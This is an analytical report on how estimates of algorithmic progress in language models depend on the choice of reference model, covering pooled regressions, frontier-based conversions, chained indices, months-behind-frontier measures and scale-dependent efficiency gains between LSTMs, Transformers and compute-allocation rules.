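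The estimates follow an odd pattern that the yearly figure doesn't show. The middle period, from October 2023 to June 2024, is already 0.702 above the base, a 7.8-fold saving (own arithmetic). Taken at face value, this means that all the progress came by mid-2024. The standard errors, 0.18 for the middle period and 0.13 for the last, are large enough to allow some progress after that. Excluding reasoning models may also matter, since every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 in the Rosetta Stone data was a reasoning model.

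Compute efficiency varies more between developers than between periods. Relative to small developers, DeepSeek's compute counts for 2.3 times as much and Microsoft's for 60.5 times. I think Microsoft's figure partly reflects how compute is counted, because the training totals for its Phi models leave out the compute behind their synthetic data. Even after allowing for period and developer, Mertens and colleagues find a 41-fold difference in efficiency between the 90th and the 10th percentile of models. The "typical" developer of a pooled reference is the middle of a very wide spread.

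Mertens and colleagues also ran the regression on the 122 models from ten major developers, and separately on the half of those models with less training compute and the half with more. I calculated the savings from the coefficients they report.

| Sample | Models | Slope per factor of ten | Rise in level, base to last period | Compute saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All developers | 809 | 0.789 | 0.692 | 7.5× |
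| Major developers | 122 | 0.885 | 0.307 | 2.2× |
| Major developers, less compute | 61 | 1.096 | 0.257 | 1.7× |
| Major developers, more compute | 61 | 0.467 | 0.799 | 51× |

The estimated saving isn't very firm, since it varies from 1.7-fold to 51-fold with the sample. The rise in the level contributes, but in the larger half the slope matters more. That half's rise of 0.799 would give a 10-fold saving with the full sample's slope, but gives a 51-fold saving with its own lower slope. The slope is also uncertain in the full sample, where its standard error is 0.192. Changing it by two standard errors in either direction, with the rise in the level held fixed, gives savings from about 4-fold to about 50-fold (own arithmetic).

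### The base period drops out

The choice of 2022–2023 as the base could not have affected the 7.5-fold growth. Because the periods share a slope, they differ only in level, and the level of the reference cancels from any ratio of multipliers. From period s to period t, the multiplier of the typical model grows by a factor of exp((b_t − b_s)/k), whichever period is the base. With the first period as the base, the three periods of Mertens and colleagues have multipliers of 1, 7.8 and 7.5. With the last period as the base, they have 0.13, 1.03 and 1 (own arithmetic). The growth from first to last is 7.5-fold either way, just as changing the base year of a price index leaves the inflation rates unchanged.

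That holds only if the periods share the same slope. Mertens and colleagues let the slope differ between periods and got 0.64, 0.77 and 0.80, with no statistically significant change. But the standard error on the last difference is 0.19, larger than the difference itself, so the test could easily miss a change that matters.

If each period has its own slope, the choice of base period can determine whether the frontier became more or less efficient. After a correction for guessing, Llama 2 70B scored 30.2% on MMLU-Pro and GPT-4.5 scored 84.6%, a gap of 2.54 in log-odds. This gap equals a 9,100-fold increase in compute on the base period's slope and a 1,500-fold increase on the last period's. Mertens and colleagues put the actual increase at about 5,000-fold. GPT-4.5 therefore used its compute 1.8 times as efficiently as Llama 2 on the base period's slope, but 0.3 times as efficiently on the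 last period's (own arithmetic).

The shared slope suggests that GPT-4.5 got less out of its compute than the model it is compared with. Mertens and colleagues divide the difference of 2.5 points of log-odds between the two models into 2.9 from compute, 0.7 from shared progress, 0.3 from the developers and −1.3 from the models themselves. Compute alone would have produced more than the whole improvement. This underlies their conclusion that compute explains 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. But the compute figure for GPT-4.5 is an outside estimate, and an overestimate would inflate the share of compute and make the model look less efficient than it is. They repeated the analysis without such estimates, with DeepSeek V3 as the last frontier model, and compute remained the largest factor.

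### Larger falls at a fixed score

Mertens and colleagues also report much larger numbers. Among the major developers, the least training compute used to reach 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold, from 10^23.1 FLOP for Google's Flan UL2 to 10^21.4 FLOP for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. When they included small developers, it fell nearly 8,000-fold.

These figures are consistent with the 7.5-fold estimate because the regression compares typical models, while the fixed-score method uses the model that reaches the threshold with the least training compute. Shared progress accounts for 7.5-fold of the 50-fold fall, and the change of developer from Google to Nvidia accounts for about tenfold. The product is above 50 because Minitron also scored slightly higher, 18.0% against 16.6%, and because the published components are rounded. Developer differences and exceptional models must account for even more of the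 8,000-fold fall.

A minimum also tends to fall as the number of models grows, even if training recipes don't change, because a larger set is more likely to include extreme cases. Models that borrow from larger ones have an advantage too. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a bigger model and retraining it on that model's outputs, and the 10^21.4 figure excludes the compute used to train the bigger model.

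The result also depends heavily on the threshold. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Erdil and Besiroglu found that the compute needed for 60% accuracy in image classification halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% halved every 0.7 months. In the Rosetta Stone paper, Ho and colleagues applied the method to narrow bands of capability and found yearly reductions in compute from 2-fold to 400-fold. The 400-fold reduction came from models between 1.2 and 1.5 on the paper's scale, and the 2-fold reduction from models above 2.0. They consider the method quite unreliable and explain why in a footnote. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from that pair would imply that efficiency grows by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, every year.

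### The 22,000-fold figure

Before capability indices existed, the best-known pooled estimate came from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They collected about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with results on two collections of text, WikiText and Penn Treebank, and measured each model's prediction error, or loss L. They started from the common formula for L in terms of parameters N and training tokens D, and added the assumption that each year of progress works as if N and D had grown by a constant percentage. Like the time-trend regression, this lets the level rise steadily and keeps the rates at which loss responds to N and D the same for all years.

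In the first version of the paper, the exponent on data is 0.040 and the yearly improvement in the data term is 0.036, so progress multiplied the effective amount of data by exp(0.036/0.040), or about 2.5, each year. It multiplied effective parameters by only 1.06. Together these make a 2.6-fold improvement a year, which halves the required compute about every 9 months (own arithmetic), close to the median of 8.4 months that Ho and colleagues report. Only the combination of the two yearly terms differs significantly from zero, not either term by itself, so the estimates are weak evidence about where the progress came from.

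The published version estimates a halving time of about 7.5 months across many variants of the equation. Extended from 2014 to 2023, this implies a roughly 22,000-fold reduction in the compute required. Ho and colleagues call this a naive extrapolation and note that no pair of models in their data shows even a 10,000-fold reduction. They add that some innovations may help only at large scale. Later experiments examined this issue by retraining old and new designs.

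A saving compounded over nine years is extremely sensitive to the halving time. The published 90% interval for the halving time is 2 to 22 months, which implies a saving of about 2 × 10^16-fold at 2 months and 30-fold at 22 months (own arithmetic). Ho and colleagues are sceptical of the fast end. I'd quote the halving time rather than the 22,000-fold saving, which comes from the same estimate but could be mistaken for a separate, more impressive finding.

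They considered whether progress changes the exponents as well as the level. Three of their fifteen model structures let exponents differ or change over time, and these predicted held-out data almost as well as the preferred one. The data are therefore compatible with both constant and changing exponents, which is also the weakness of the slope test by Mertens and colleagues.

### When developers choose compute with their recipe in mind

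In all these regressions, progress is whatever compute doesn't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to the Solow residual, the growth in output that economists attribute to technology because they can't trace it to labour or capital. The residual is accurate only if the effect of compute is estimated accurately, and that estimate may be biased because developers don't choose their compute at random.

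Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, works out the consequences for the 2024 paper. The 2024 paper's equation treats all developers in a given year as having equally good algorithms, which would rule out Anthropic being ahead of xAI, or either being ahead of a university. Whitfill adds a term ε for the quality of a developer's algorithms relative to others of the same year, and asks what happens if ε is correlated with the amount of data.

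If developers with better algorithms also use more data, the regression attributes part of their advantage to data. The estimated exponent β is then too high, and estimated progress, which is the yearly term divided by β, is too low. If they use less data, the errors reverse. Both cases are plausible. A company with a strong engineering team may be good at both gathering data and designing algorithms, but a company whose algorithms already put it in the lead may see no reason to pay for a bigger training run.

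To see the size of the effect, Whitfill simulated losses using the actual dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 paper and a known rate of progress of 45% a year. The regression estimated 16.5% a year when the correlation between data and quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. Whitfill warns that the magnitudes depend on how much developers are assumed to differ.

Separate period levels don't fix this, because they remove the link between compute and recipe quality only across periods, and Whitfill's correlation arises among developers within a period. The developer levels of Mertens and colleagues also remove lasting differences between companies, but the slope is still too steep if a company saves its best recipe for its largest run.

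Whitfill's estimate of the actual bias is less convincing. Experiments that vary the amount of data under fixed algorithms put β at about 0.37, roughly nine times the 0.040 from the pooled data. Whitfill suggests, as a first pass, that progress is therefore overstated about ninefold. For the data term, that would reduce progress from 2.5-fold to 1.1-fold a year (my arithmetic).

This calculation corrects β and leaves the yearly term at 0.036, but in Whitfill's own derivation the two errors are tied together. Whatever the split, data and algorithms must jointly explain the same yearly fall in the loss. If g is the yearly growth of ln D, then

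0.040 g + 0.036 = 0.37 g + (true yearly term)

and the true yearly term is 0.036 − 0.33 g. It is negative as soon as datasets grow by more than about 12% a year (own arithmetic). They grew far faster than that, so a value of 0.37 in this equation would mean that algorithms got worse between 2012 and 2023. Selection can't be the main reason for the ninefold gap.

The gap has other possible explanations. Ho and colleagues point to the range of compute, since about 80% of their models with known compute lie between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, where rival scaling laws have similar slopes and are hard to tell apart. Their main equation also leaves out the floor, the part of the loss that no amount of data removes, while the experimental estimates include it. If the floor makes up half the loss, an exponent of 0.37 in an equation with a floor would appear as at most 0.19 in one without it (own arithmetic).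 Leaving out the floor shrinks the yearly term in the same proportion, so this part of the gap wouldn't distort the rate of progress. Ho and colleagues doubt that the missing floor explains the gap because their exponents hardly changed when they added one, but they also say that they can't estimate the floor well from their data.

Whitfill's general point still holds, and it applies to the Rosetta Stone regressions and to Mertens and colleagues as much as to the 2024 paper. Adding more models of the same kind won't remove the bias. Whitfill recommends running experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, or using an outside event that changed how much compute developers had without changing their algorithms.

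### Compute units tied to a year

Forecasters use a looser pooled reference when they attach a year to the unit. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra forecast when developers would be able to train transformative AI, meaning AI with a very large effect on the world. According to Epoch AI's summary, her framework estimates how much compute the training would take with the architectures and algorithms of 2020, measured in 2020-FLOP, and then when someone could afford that much. Tom Davidson's later model of the speed of AI progress uses the algorithms of 2022 as its reference.

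A unit of this kind holds only methods fixed. The price of computing, company spending and the length of training runs can all change, and real compute grows with them. Better algorithms multiply that compute. A developer who uses 10^27 actual FLOP with algorithms ten times as efficient as those of 2020 has used 10^28 2020-FLOP. The requirement stays constant in this unit, while the same amount of real compute converts to more 2020-FLOP each year.

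Converting between units of two different years requires a rate of progress, and the estimates above are far apart. Suppose a system requires 10^30 2020-FLOP. At 2.7-fold a year, the same requirement is about 1.4 × 10^29 2022-FLOP, and at 20-fold a year it is 2.5 × 10^27 (own arithmetic). A single conversion factor holds at every scale only if the two years share a slope.

"The algorithms of 2020" is also a vaguer reference than a model family. Developers in 2020 used many recipes, none of them near 10^30 FLOP, so the forecaster has to imagine how the typical recipe, or perhaps the best one, would perform at that scale. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports a later check of the forecasts, which found that Cotra and Davidson had both underestimated the yearly growth in effective compute. An error in that growth rate changes the predicted date at which developers reach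 the requirement, but not the number of 2020-FLOP required. Nobody can check that number without training a model on 2020 methods at that scale.

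## Taking the current frontier as the reference

A pooled fit describes the typical developer, so analysts who want to describe the companies whose models set the records use the frontier as the reference. They do this in three ways. Some draw one conversion line through the successive record-holders. Some measure each year's gain against a new reference and multiply the yearly results together. Others leave compute out and express a score as months ahead of or behind the frontier.

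### A line through the record-holders

Ho and colleagues find that the frontier score rises by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, a line through the frontier has a slope of 0.55/ln 5, or about 0.34, twice the average of Meta's families. Fivefold is roughly the growth rate at which Ho and colleagues' family and pooled slopes imply the same total progress. On the frontier line, the 1.05-unit gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 converts to a 22-fold increase in compute, compared with 520-fold on the family average. Calculations here are this report's own unless a source is named.

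As with a single line through pooled models, the extra steepness comes from better methods. If a fixed recipe has slope k, the level rises by g_b a year and the logarithm of compute rises by g_F a year, then

frontier slope = k + g_b/g_F

With the family average of 0.168 for k and 0.297 for the yearly rise in level, this gives 0.35. Using the line treats every gain from better recipes as a gain from compute.

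When the current frontier is the reference, the efficiency multiplier stays near 1. Each year, the newest frontier model's equivalent compute grows by a factor of exp(0.55/0.34), or about 5, and its actual compute grows by the same factor. The multiplier would also stay near 1 if recipes hadn't improved and the whole rise in capability had come from compute. Comparing every new model with a contemporary architecture also gives zero growth in efficiency.

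Calculating the 22-fold figure doesn't require a slope. Dividing the gap of 1.05 by the frontier's yearly gain of 0.55 gives 1.9 years of progress. With frontier compute growing fivefold a year, that converts to 5^1.9, or about 22-fold. If compute grew only threefold a year, the same gap would convert to 8-fold. The figure therefore depends heavily on how fast companies expanded their training runs.

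Faster progress also reduces the compute equivalent of a given score gap. Ho and colleagues looked for an acceleration and found that a break in April 2024 fit best, with scores rising 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after. If compute grows fivefold a year in both periods, the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 equals a 120-fold increase in compute at the earlier pace and a 12-fold increase at the later one.

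The line is useful for planning, but it doesn't show what more compute alone would achieve. A gain of one unit corresponds to about 19 times as much compute, spread over 1.8 years in which training recipes also improve. A developer who used 19 times as much compute tomorrow would not have those improvements and, going by the family average, would gain only about half a unit.

The multiplier changes if the mix of compute and methods changes. Suppose compute growth slows to twofold a year while methods improve as before. The frontier then gains about 0.41 units a year, and its multiplier on the old line grows 1.7-fold a year. Methods are still improving at the same rate, so this growth does not reflect faster algorithmic progress. A multiplier other than 1 on a frontier line is a sign that developers have changed their mix of compute and methods, and the analyst then has to find out which part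 changed.

### Undisclosed compute, GPT-5 and Grok 4

The fivefold growth had to be assumed because few leading developers publish their training compute. Epoch AI lists compute estimates for models tested by METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. Of the reasoning models that set a record on the ECI, only GPT-5 has a figure in that list. The entry for Gemini 2.5 Pro has a note that the model very likely used more than 10^25 FLOP, and the entries for o1 and o3 are blank.

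The notes give compute estimates for Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, but Epoch AI inferred them from benchmark scores and left them out of the compute column. Anyone fitting a line from score to compute should also leave them out, because including them would partly recover the relation Epoch AI used to make the estimates.

Even among models with compute estimates, the slope depends on which ones are chosen. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10^25 and xAI's Grok 4 at 5 × 10^26. A line from GPT-4 to Grok 4 has a slope of 0.29, while a line from GPT-4 to GPT-5 has a slope of 0.92. The interval for GPT-5 runs from 2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. At the lower end, GPT-5 would have used slightly less compute than the central estimate for GPT-4, and the slope would be negative. The Grok 4 figure is also rough. Epoch AI assumed that Grok 4 started from the same pre-training as Grok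 3, then added a middle value between a low and a high guess for the compute used in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

With a trend slope of 0.34 and GPT-4's multiplier set to 1, GPT-5's multiplier is about 7 and Grok 4's is about 0.6. The built-in value of 1 holds for the frontier on average, but individual models can be far from it.

These two models were released a month apart in the summer of 2025, and comparing them gives the 240-million-fold yearly gain (5^12) that Ho and colleagues warn about. If the models had been released in the opposite order, the same method would have shown efficiency falling at the same yearly rate.

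Grok 4 and GPT-5 reached similar scores at about the same time with very different compute budgets, so neither figure describes how methods changed that summer. Such a difference distorts the yearly rate more when the period is short. In a series that begins with GPT-4, a fivefold difference in the final model's compute changes the yearly rate by a factor of about 2, because the series covers more than two years. Over the single month between Grok 4 and GPT-5, annualizing raises the fivefold difference to the twelfth power, which gives an absurd rate.

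The record-holders' training recipes also varied, and the later models are reasoning models, so the extra computation they use when answering is again counted as training compute. Selecting models for setting records adds a further bias, because a model is more likely to enter the frontier set if its measured score happens to be too high.

### A new reference every year

Chaining avoids the built-in multiplier of 1 by holding the recipe fixed within each step. The analyst converts one year's capability gain into training compute using the slope of a recipe from that year, does the same for the next year with a newer recipe, and multiplies the results.

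The table below covers three hypothetical years in which the frontier gains 0.55 units a year. The slopes are those of LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, and are only illustrative, since Meta didn't release the three families a year apart. The last column is the total divided by 125, which is how much actual compute would have grown over the three years if it grew fivefold a year.

| Reference | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Equivalent compute after three years | Efficiency multiplier after three years |
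|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chained: 0.18, then 0.20, then 0.12 | 21× | 16× | 98× | 32,500× | 260× |
| Fixed at 0.18 | 21× | 21× | 21× | 9,600× | 77× |
| Fixed at 0.20 | 16× | 16× | 16× | 3,800× | 31× |
| Fixed at 0.12 | 98× | 98× | 98× | 940,000× | 7,500× |
| Frontier line, 0.34 | 5× | 5× | 5× | 125× | 1× |

The chained total lies between the fixed totals, but it differs from the roughly 20,000 given by a fixed slope of 0.167, the mean of the three slopes. Low slopes have more influence on the chained total because the slope is in the denominator of the exponent.

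Statistical offices face a similar choice with price indices. For a fixed-base index, they take the goods that households bought in one year and price that basket in every later year. For a chained index, they update the basket regularly, measure each period's price change on the current basket, and multiply the changes. It is clear what an index with a fixed basket measures, but after a long time the basket contains goods that hardly anyone buys. The slope plays the same role as the basket when scores are converted into compute.

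Chaining has the same advantage here. A fixed LLaMA reference requires extrapolating its line across the 40 ECI points up to GPT-5. One year of frontier progress is only about 13 points, so each link of a chain could stay much closer to its data. Independent errors in the links also partly cancel. Over the three years, a 10% error in a single fixed slope of 0.18 changes the total by a factor of about 2.5, while separate 10% errors in three yearly slopes typically change it by about 1.7. An error common to all three slopes, such as one caused by help from teacher models in every family, doesn't cancel.

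A shorter extrapolation requires a well-documented family near the frontier each year, and such families are rare. In Epoch AI's table, the best LLaMA 2 model was almost 13 points below GPT-4 when Meta released it in July 2023, so a chain that used it would begin with an extrapolation as long as the link itself. A year later, Llama 3.1-405B was only a point below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but its family has the suspiciously low slope. Replacing 0.12 with 0.18 in the third link reduces the chained total from 32,500 to about 7,100, and would reduce every later year's total by the same factor.

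With a fixed reference, 9,600 is an estimate of how much more compute one recipe would need. The chained total of 32,500 doesn't correspond to any recipe, so it can't be used as an estimate of the compute needed for a training run.

The chained total also depends on the size and order of the steps between the first and last scores. Suppose the frontier gains the same 1.65 units in total, but in steps of 0.35, 0.61 and 0.69. The chained total is then about 46,000, but with the steps in the opposite order it is 18,000. Each fixed reference gives the same total in both cases, because that total depends only on the first and last scores. A chain is therefore suited to measuring how fast the field moved in each year, judged by that year's recipes. A fixed recipe is easier to interpret when measuring the distance between two particular models, even though it requires a longer extrapolation.

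### Months ahead of or behind the frontier

An analyst can calculate a lag in months without compute figures. The analyst fits a trend to the record scores over time, finds the date when the trend reached a model's score, and compares that date with the model's release date.

Using data from September 2026, Epoch AI finds that frontier scores have risen linearly by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released on 24 April 2026, scores 149.2. The trend line passed that score in mid-July 2025, so the model was about nine months behind the frontier. The lag is 8.5 months if measured from the release of GPT-5, the first model to score that high, and 10.6 months if measured by converting the 12.5-point gap to GPT-5.5 Pro, the best model at the time, into months of progress. The 90% interval around DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score corresponds to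 a range of about three months in the lag.

The number of points that equals a month of frontier progress depends on the frontier's pace, which has changed. Epoch AI's analysis of models up to December 2025 puts the best-fitting break at 8 April 2024. The frontier rose 8.3 points a year before that date (90% interval 6 to 11) and 15.5 points a year after it (13 to 18). That is about 0.7 points a month before the break and 1.3 after it.

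A developer that stays 8 points behind the frontier is 11.5 months behind at the old pace and 6.2 months behind at the new one. It appears to have almost halved its lag, even though the gap in points hasn't changed. If it instead stays exactly a year behind, its gap widens from 8.3 points in 2023 to 15.5 in 2025. On a fixed recipe with a slope of 4 ECI points, its deficit in equivalent compute grows from 8-fold to 48-fold.

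The date of the break is also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval runs from March 2023 to August 2024, although a line with a break fit better than a single straight line on both of Epoch AI's measures in most resampled datasets. Ho and colleagues found a similar result, but their method also detected acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none, which is a reason for caution. Still, Epoch AI's separate analysis also supports a change of pace.

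Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds that two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fit the data better than most alternatives. Separate lines allow for a sudden jump as well as a faster pace. In the September data, the line for reasoning models starts almost 5 points above the other line, which rises only about 6 points a year. This makes some scores hard to date. The slower line reaches 135 in late January 2025, but OpenAI's o1-mini had already scored above that in September 2024. The jump may also explain part of the difference between 14 and 15.5 points a year, since a continuous line with a break in slope can only fit a jump by becoming steeper.

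The choice of test also matters. The same report found an acceleration on three of its four measures, including the ECI and METR's task lengths, but not on an index built from WeirdML, where a single straight line fit best. A developer that stays a constant number of points behind the frontier would therefore appear to catch up in months on those three measures, while its lag on the fourth would stay the same. Epoch AI notes that the three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, so the conversion of ECI points into fewer months may not apply to other kinds of work.

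No single model leads in every field. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the highest overall score, 166, and a record 170 in mathematics. In software engineering it scores 164, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Converting that 3-point gap into months requires knowing how fast software engineering scores rise, which may differ from the pace of overall scores.

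Leads are harder to date than lags, because the frontier hasn't yet reached the score. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 by November 2026, above the trend for reasoning models before Astra. That trend would reach 174 in April 2027 if extended, so the lead is about five months. But 174 is at the upper edge of Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for mid-November, so the score is only weak evidence that the pace has increased again.

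The scores may have shifted in the meantime. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new way of estimating the index, and Claude Fable 5.1's score went from 164 in Lee to 166 in *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Two points correspond to almost two months on the trend, so an analyst who wants to convert a score into a date should take the score and the trend from the same edition of the index.

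Time behind the frontier works best for questions about competition and warning time. Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, scores about the same on cybersecurity as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. If that lag holds, defenders have roughly half a year after a capability first appears in a closed model before it appears in one that anyone can run. They can use this estimate without knowing how much compute went into either model, or how much of the gain came from better methods.

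## Why the answer changes when recipes scale at different rates

Most of the estimates above assume that a better recipe saves the same fraction of compute at every scale. But a new recipe may also gain more from each increase in compute, so that it saves a larger fraction in larger runs. In that case, the choice of reference models can change whether a series of models appears to have become more efficient at all.

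Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, encountered this problem while looking for the inventions behind the 22,000-fold saving in training compute that earlier work had extrapolated from pooled models. Together, the inventions they tested on small models reduced compute by a factor of less than 10, and published estimates for other inventions added another factor of less than 10. To find the rest, they compared recipes at several scales.

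### A multiplier for each amount of compute

Gundlach and colleagues define the compute-equivalent gain function, f, for an old recipe A and a new recipe A′, so that a model trained with A on compute C performs as well as a model trained with A′ on compute C/f(C). The efficiency multiplier at compute C is f(C). If f(10^20) is 3 and f(10^24) is 30 (invented figures), the new recipe needs a third of the compute to match an old run of 10^20 FLOP, and a thirtieth to match one of 10^24. If the old recipe stops improving at some level of performance, f is undefined beyond that level, because no amount of compute would get the old recipe past it.

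One test at any scale is enough to measure the improvement if f is constant. But when f changes with C, the improvement depends on scale, and a test on small models can give a badly wrong estimate of its value in large ones.

Three kinds of model matter here. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory of what it has read. A Transformer, the design that replaced it after 2017, relates each token directly to the others and can process a whole passage in parallel during training. A mixture-of-experts model is a Transformer with many specialised sub-networks. Each token uses only a few of them, so the model can have many more parameters without a proportional rise in compute. A Transformer that uses all its parameters for every token is called dense.

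### Small LSTMs and small Transformers

Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with about 1.6 to 29 million parameters, and LSTMs of similar sizes, on C4, a large collection of web text. They trained each model on 40 tokens per parameter. To choose the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, they tried eight values at each of eleven sizes for each architecture and used the results to set the rate for the other sizes.

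They then fitted power laws to the lowest loss at each amount of compute, starting at 10^16 FLOP. Before fitting, they subtracted 1.9, their estimate of the floor in the loss on this text:

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^−0.067

Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^−0.093

Ten times as much compute removes 14% of the LSTM's remaining loss and 19% of the Transformer's (own arithmetic). This difference accumulates as the loss falls. To reach a remaining loss of 3.4 (a total loss of 5.3), the LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer. To reach a remaining loss of 2.5, it needs 29 times as much.

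The formula for f follows from setting the two remaining losses equal, with C for the LSTM and C/f for the Transformer:

39.7 × C^−0.067 = 86.2 × (C/f)^−0.093

Solving for f gives

f(C) = (39.7/86.2)^(1/0.093) × C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ 0.00024 × C^0.28

If the exponents were equal, C would be raised to the power zero and f would be constant. Because the Transformer's exponent is larger, f nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute.

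When recipes scale at different rates, a multiplier "at 10^23 FLOP" is ambiguous, because either model could have used the 10^23 FLOP. A Transformer needs about 650 times less compute to match an LSTM trained with 10^23 FLOP, while an LSTM needs about 7,900 times more compute to match a Transformer trained with 10^23 FLOP (own arithmetic). The second figure is larger because it compares the models at a much lower loss, where the gap in compute is wider. If the multiplier were constant, the two figures would be the same.

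Most other changes to the recipe had little effect on the exponent. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" Transformer by undoing later changes to the activation function, the normalization, the encoding of word order and the learning-rate schedule. Its exponent is 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's 0.093. On the fitted lines, this difference would raise the modern recipe's advantage from about 1.1-fold at 10^16 FLOP to 2.2-fold at 10^23 (own arithmetic), a far smaller increase than the one from replacing LSTMs with Transformers.

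In the experiments, multiplying the savings from individual changes also overestimated total progress, even at a single scale. At a loss of 5.3, the individual improvements from the LSTM to the modern Transformer multiply to 21.7×, but the measured difference between the two complete recipes is 7.9×. For the four changes undone in the retro Transformer, the product is 3.55× and the measured gain is 1.33×. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that an old component reduces efficiency more in a modern recipe than it did alongside the components of its own time.

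### The same models at 63% and at 0% a year

Gundlach and colleagues then imagine a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers trained with the same recipe on ever larger budgets. They estimate from the literature that such a model needs half the compute of a dense Transformer. Every model in the series therefore has a multiplier of 2 relative to dense Transformers, so efficiency doesn't grow over time. If the reference models are LSTMs instead, the multiplier grows by about 63% a year.

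The table shows this report's own recalculation of the example from the two power laws. It assumes that the first run uses 10^23 FLOP and that training compute grows 4.2-fold a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues use for the frontier.

| Year | Compute used | Equivalent compute, dense Transformer | Multiplier | Equivalent compute, LSTM | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^23 | 2.0 × 10^23 | 2 | 2.1 × 10^27 | 21,000 |
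| 1 | 4.2 × 10^23 | 8.4 × 10^23 | 2 | 1.5 × 10^28 | 36,000 |
| 2 | 1.8 × 10^24 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 2 | 1.1 × 10^29 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 7.4 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 2 | 8.2 × 10^29 | 110,000 |

The LSTM column grows by 75% a year rather than 63%. If the yearly budget went to the LSTM instead, the same power laws would give 49%. The published figure lies between the two and probably comes from a slightly different fit or growth rate.

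Nobody improves the recipe in this example, and the multiplier against LSTMs rises only because budgets rise. Matching the year 0 model in year 3 would take as much compute as it did in year 0. The 0% is therefore the right answer to whether existing capabilities are coming to need less compute to train. The 63% describes how quickly an LSTM developer would fall behind if both followed their fitted lines.

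A model's multiplier against LSTMs equals its multiplier against dense Transformers, times how many times more compute an LSTM would need than a dense Transformer to reach the same loss. That ratio keeps growing along this series, so at least one of the two multipliers must change. A chained growth rate that switched its reference from LSTMs to dense Transformers would include the growth against LSTMs only up to the year of the switch.

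### A reference that follows Kaplan's allocation

Scale-dependence can also come from how developers divide compute between parameters and training tokens, even without a new architecture. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most of any extra compute on a larger model. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that parameters and tokens should grow at roughly the same rate, and trained the Chinchilla model accordingly. Later studies traced Kaplan's result to the small size of the test models, how the team counted parameters, and a fixed warm-up period at the start of training.

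At 10^23 FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives a model with about 220 billion parameters and 75 billion training tokens. The formula that Gundlach and colleagues use for the Chinchilla rule gives about 15 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens (own arithmetic). They calculate how much compute the Chinchilla rule needs to match a Kaplan run of size C, and call the resulting multiplier M(C). For large runs they approximate it by

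M(C) ≈ 6.13 × 10^−12 × C^0.508

They suggest using this power-law approximation from roughly 10^23 FLOP upward, but it is accurate only well above that. The table compares it with their full formula, using my own calculations.

| Compute under Kaplan's rule | M(C), full formula | M(C), power law |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 FLOP | 2.6 | too small a run |
| 10^19 FLOP | 1.0 | too small a run |
| 10^21 FLOP | 1.9 | too small a run |
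| 10^23 FLOP | 7.3 | 3.0 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 47 | 31 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 390 | 320 |

Around 10^19 FLOP the two rules are almost equally good, so a test at that scale would give little evidence that Kaplan's rule needed correcting. The multiplier's growth rate on this reference also changes with scale. If the budget under Kaplan's rule grows 4.2-fold a year, the multiplier rises by about 13% a year between 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP, and by about 83% a year between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP (own arithmetic).

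As with LSTMs, the multiplier depends on which run has the stated budget. Matching a Chinchilla-style run of 10^23 FLOP would take a Kaplan-style run of 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, a multiplier of 27 instead of 7.3 (own arithmetic). Gundlach and colleagues derived these values from a published formula for loss rather than measuring them in experiments, so the values hold only to the extent that the formula does.

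### What the exponents have to support

If two recipes follow power laws with different exponents and the same floor, the compute saving from one to the other must depend on scale. A series of models can then have a constant multiplier relative to one reference and a growing multiplier relative to the other. Both statements follow from algebra, so better measurements wouldn't change them. Measurements could still change the conclusions about whether LSTMs and Transformers follow such laws up to the budgets of large models, how fast the gap grows, and whether the mixture-of-experts saving stays at 2×.

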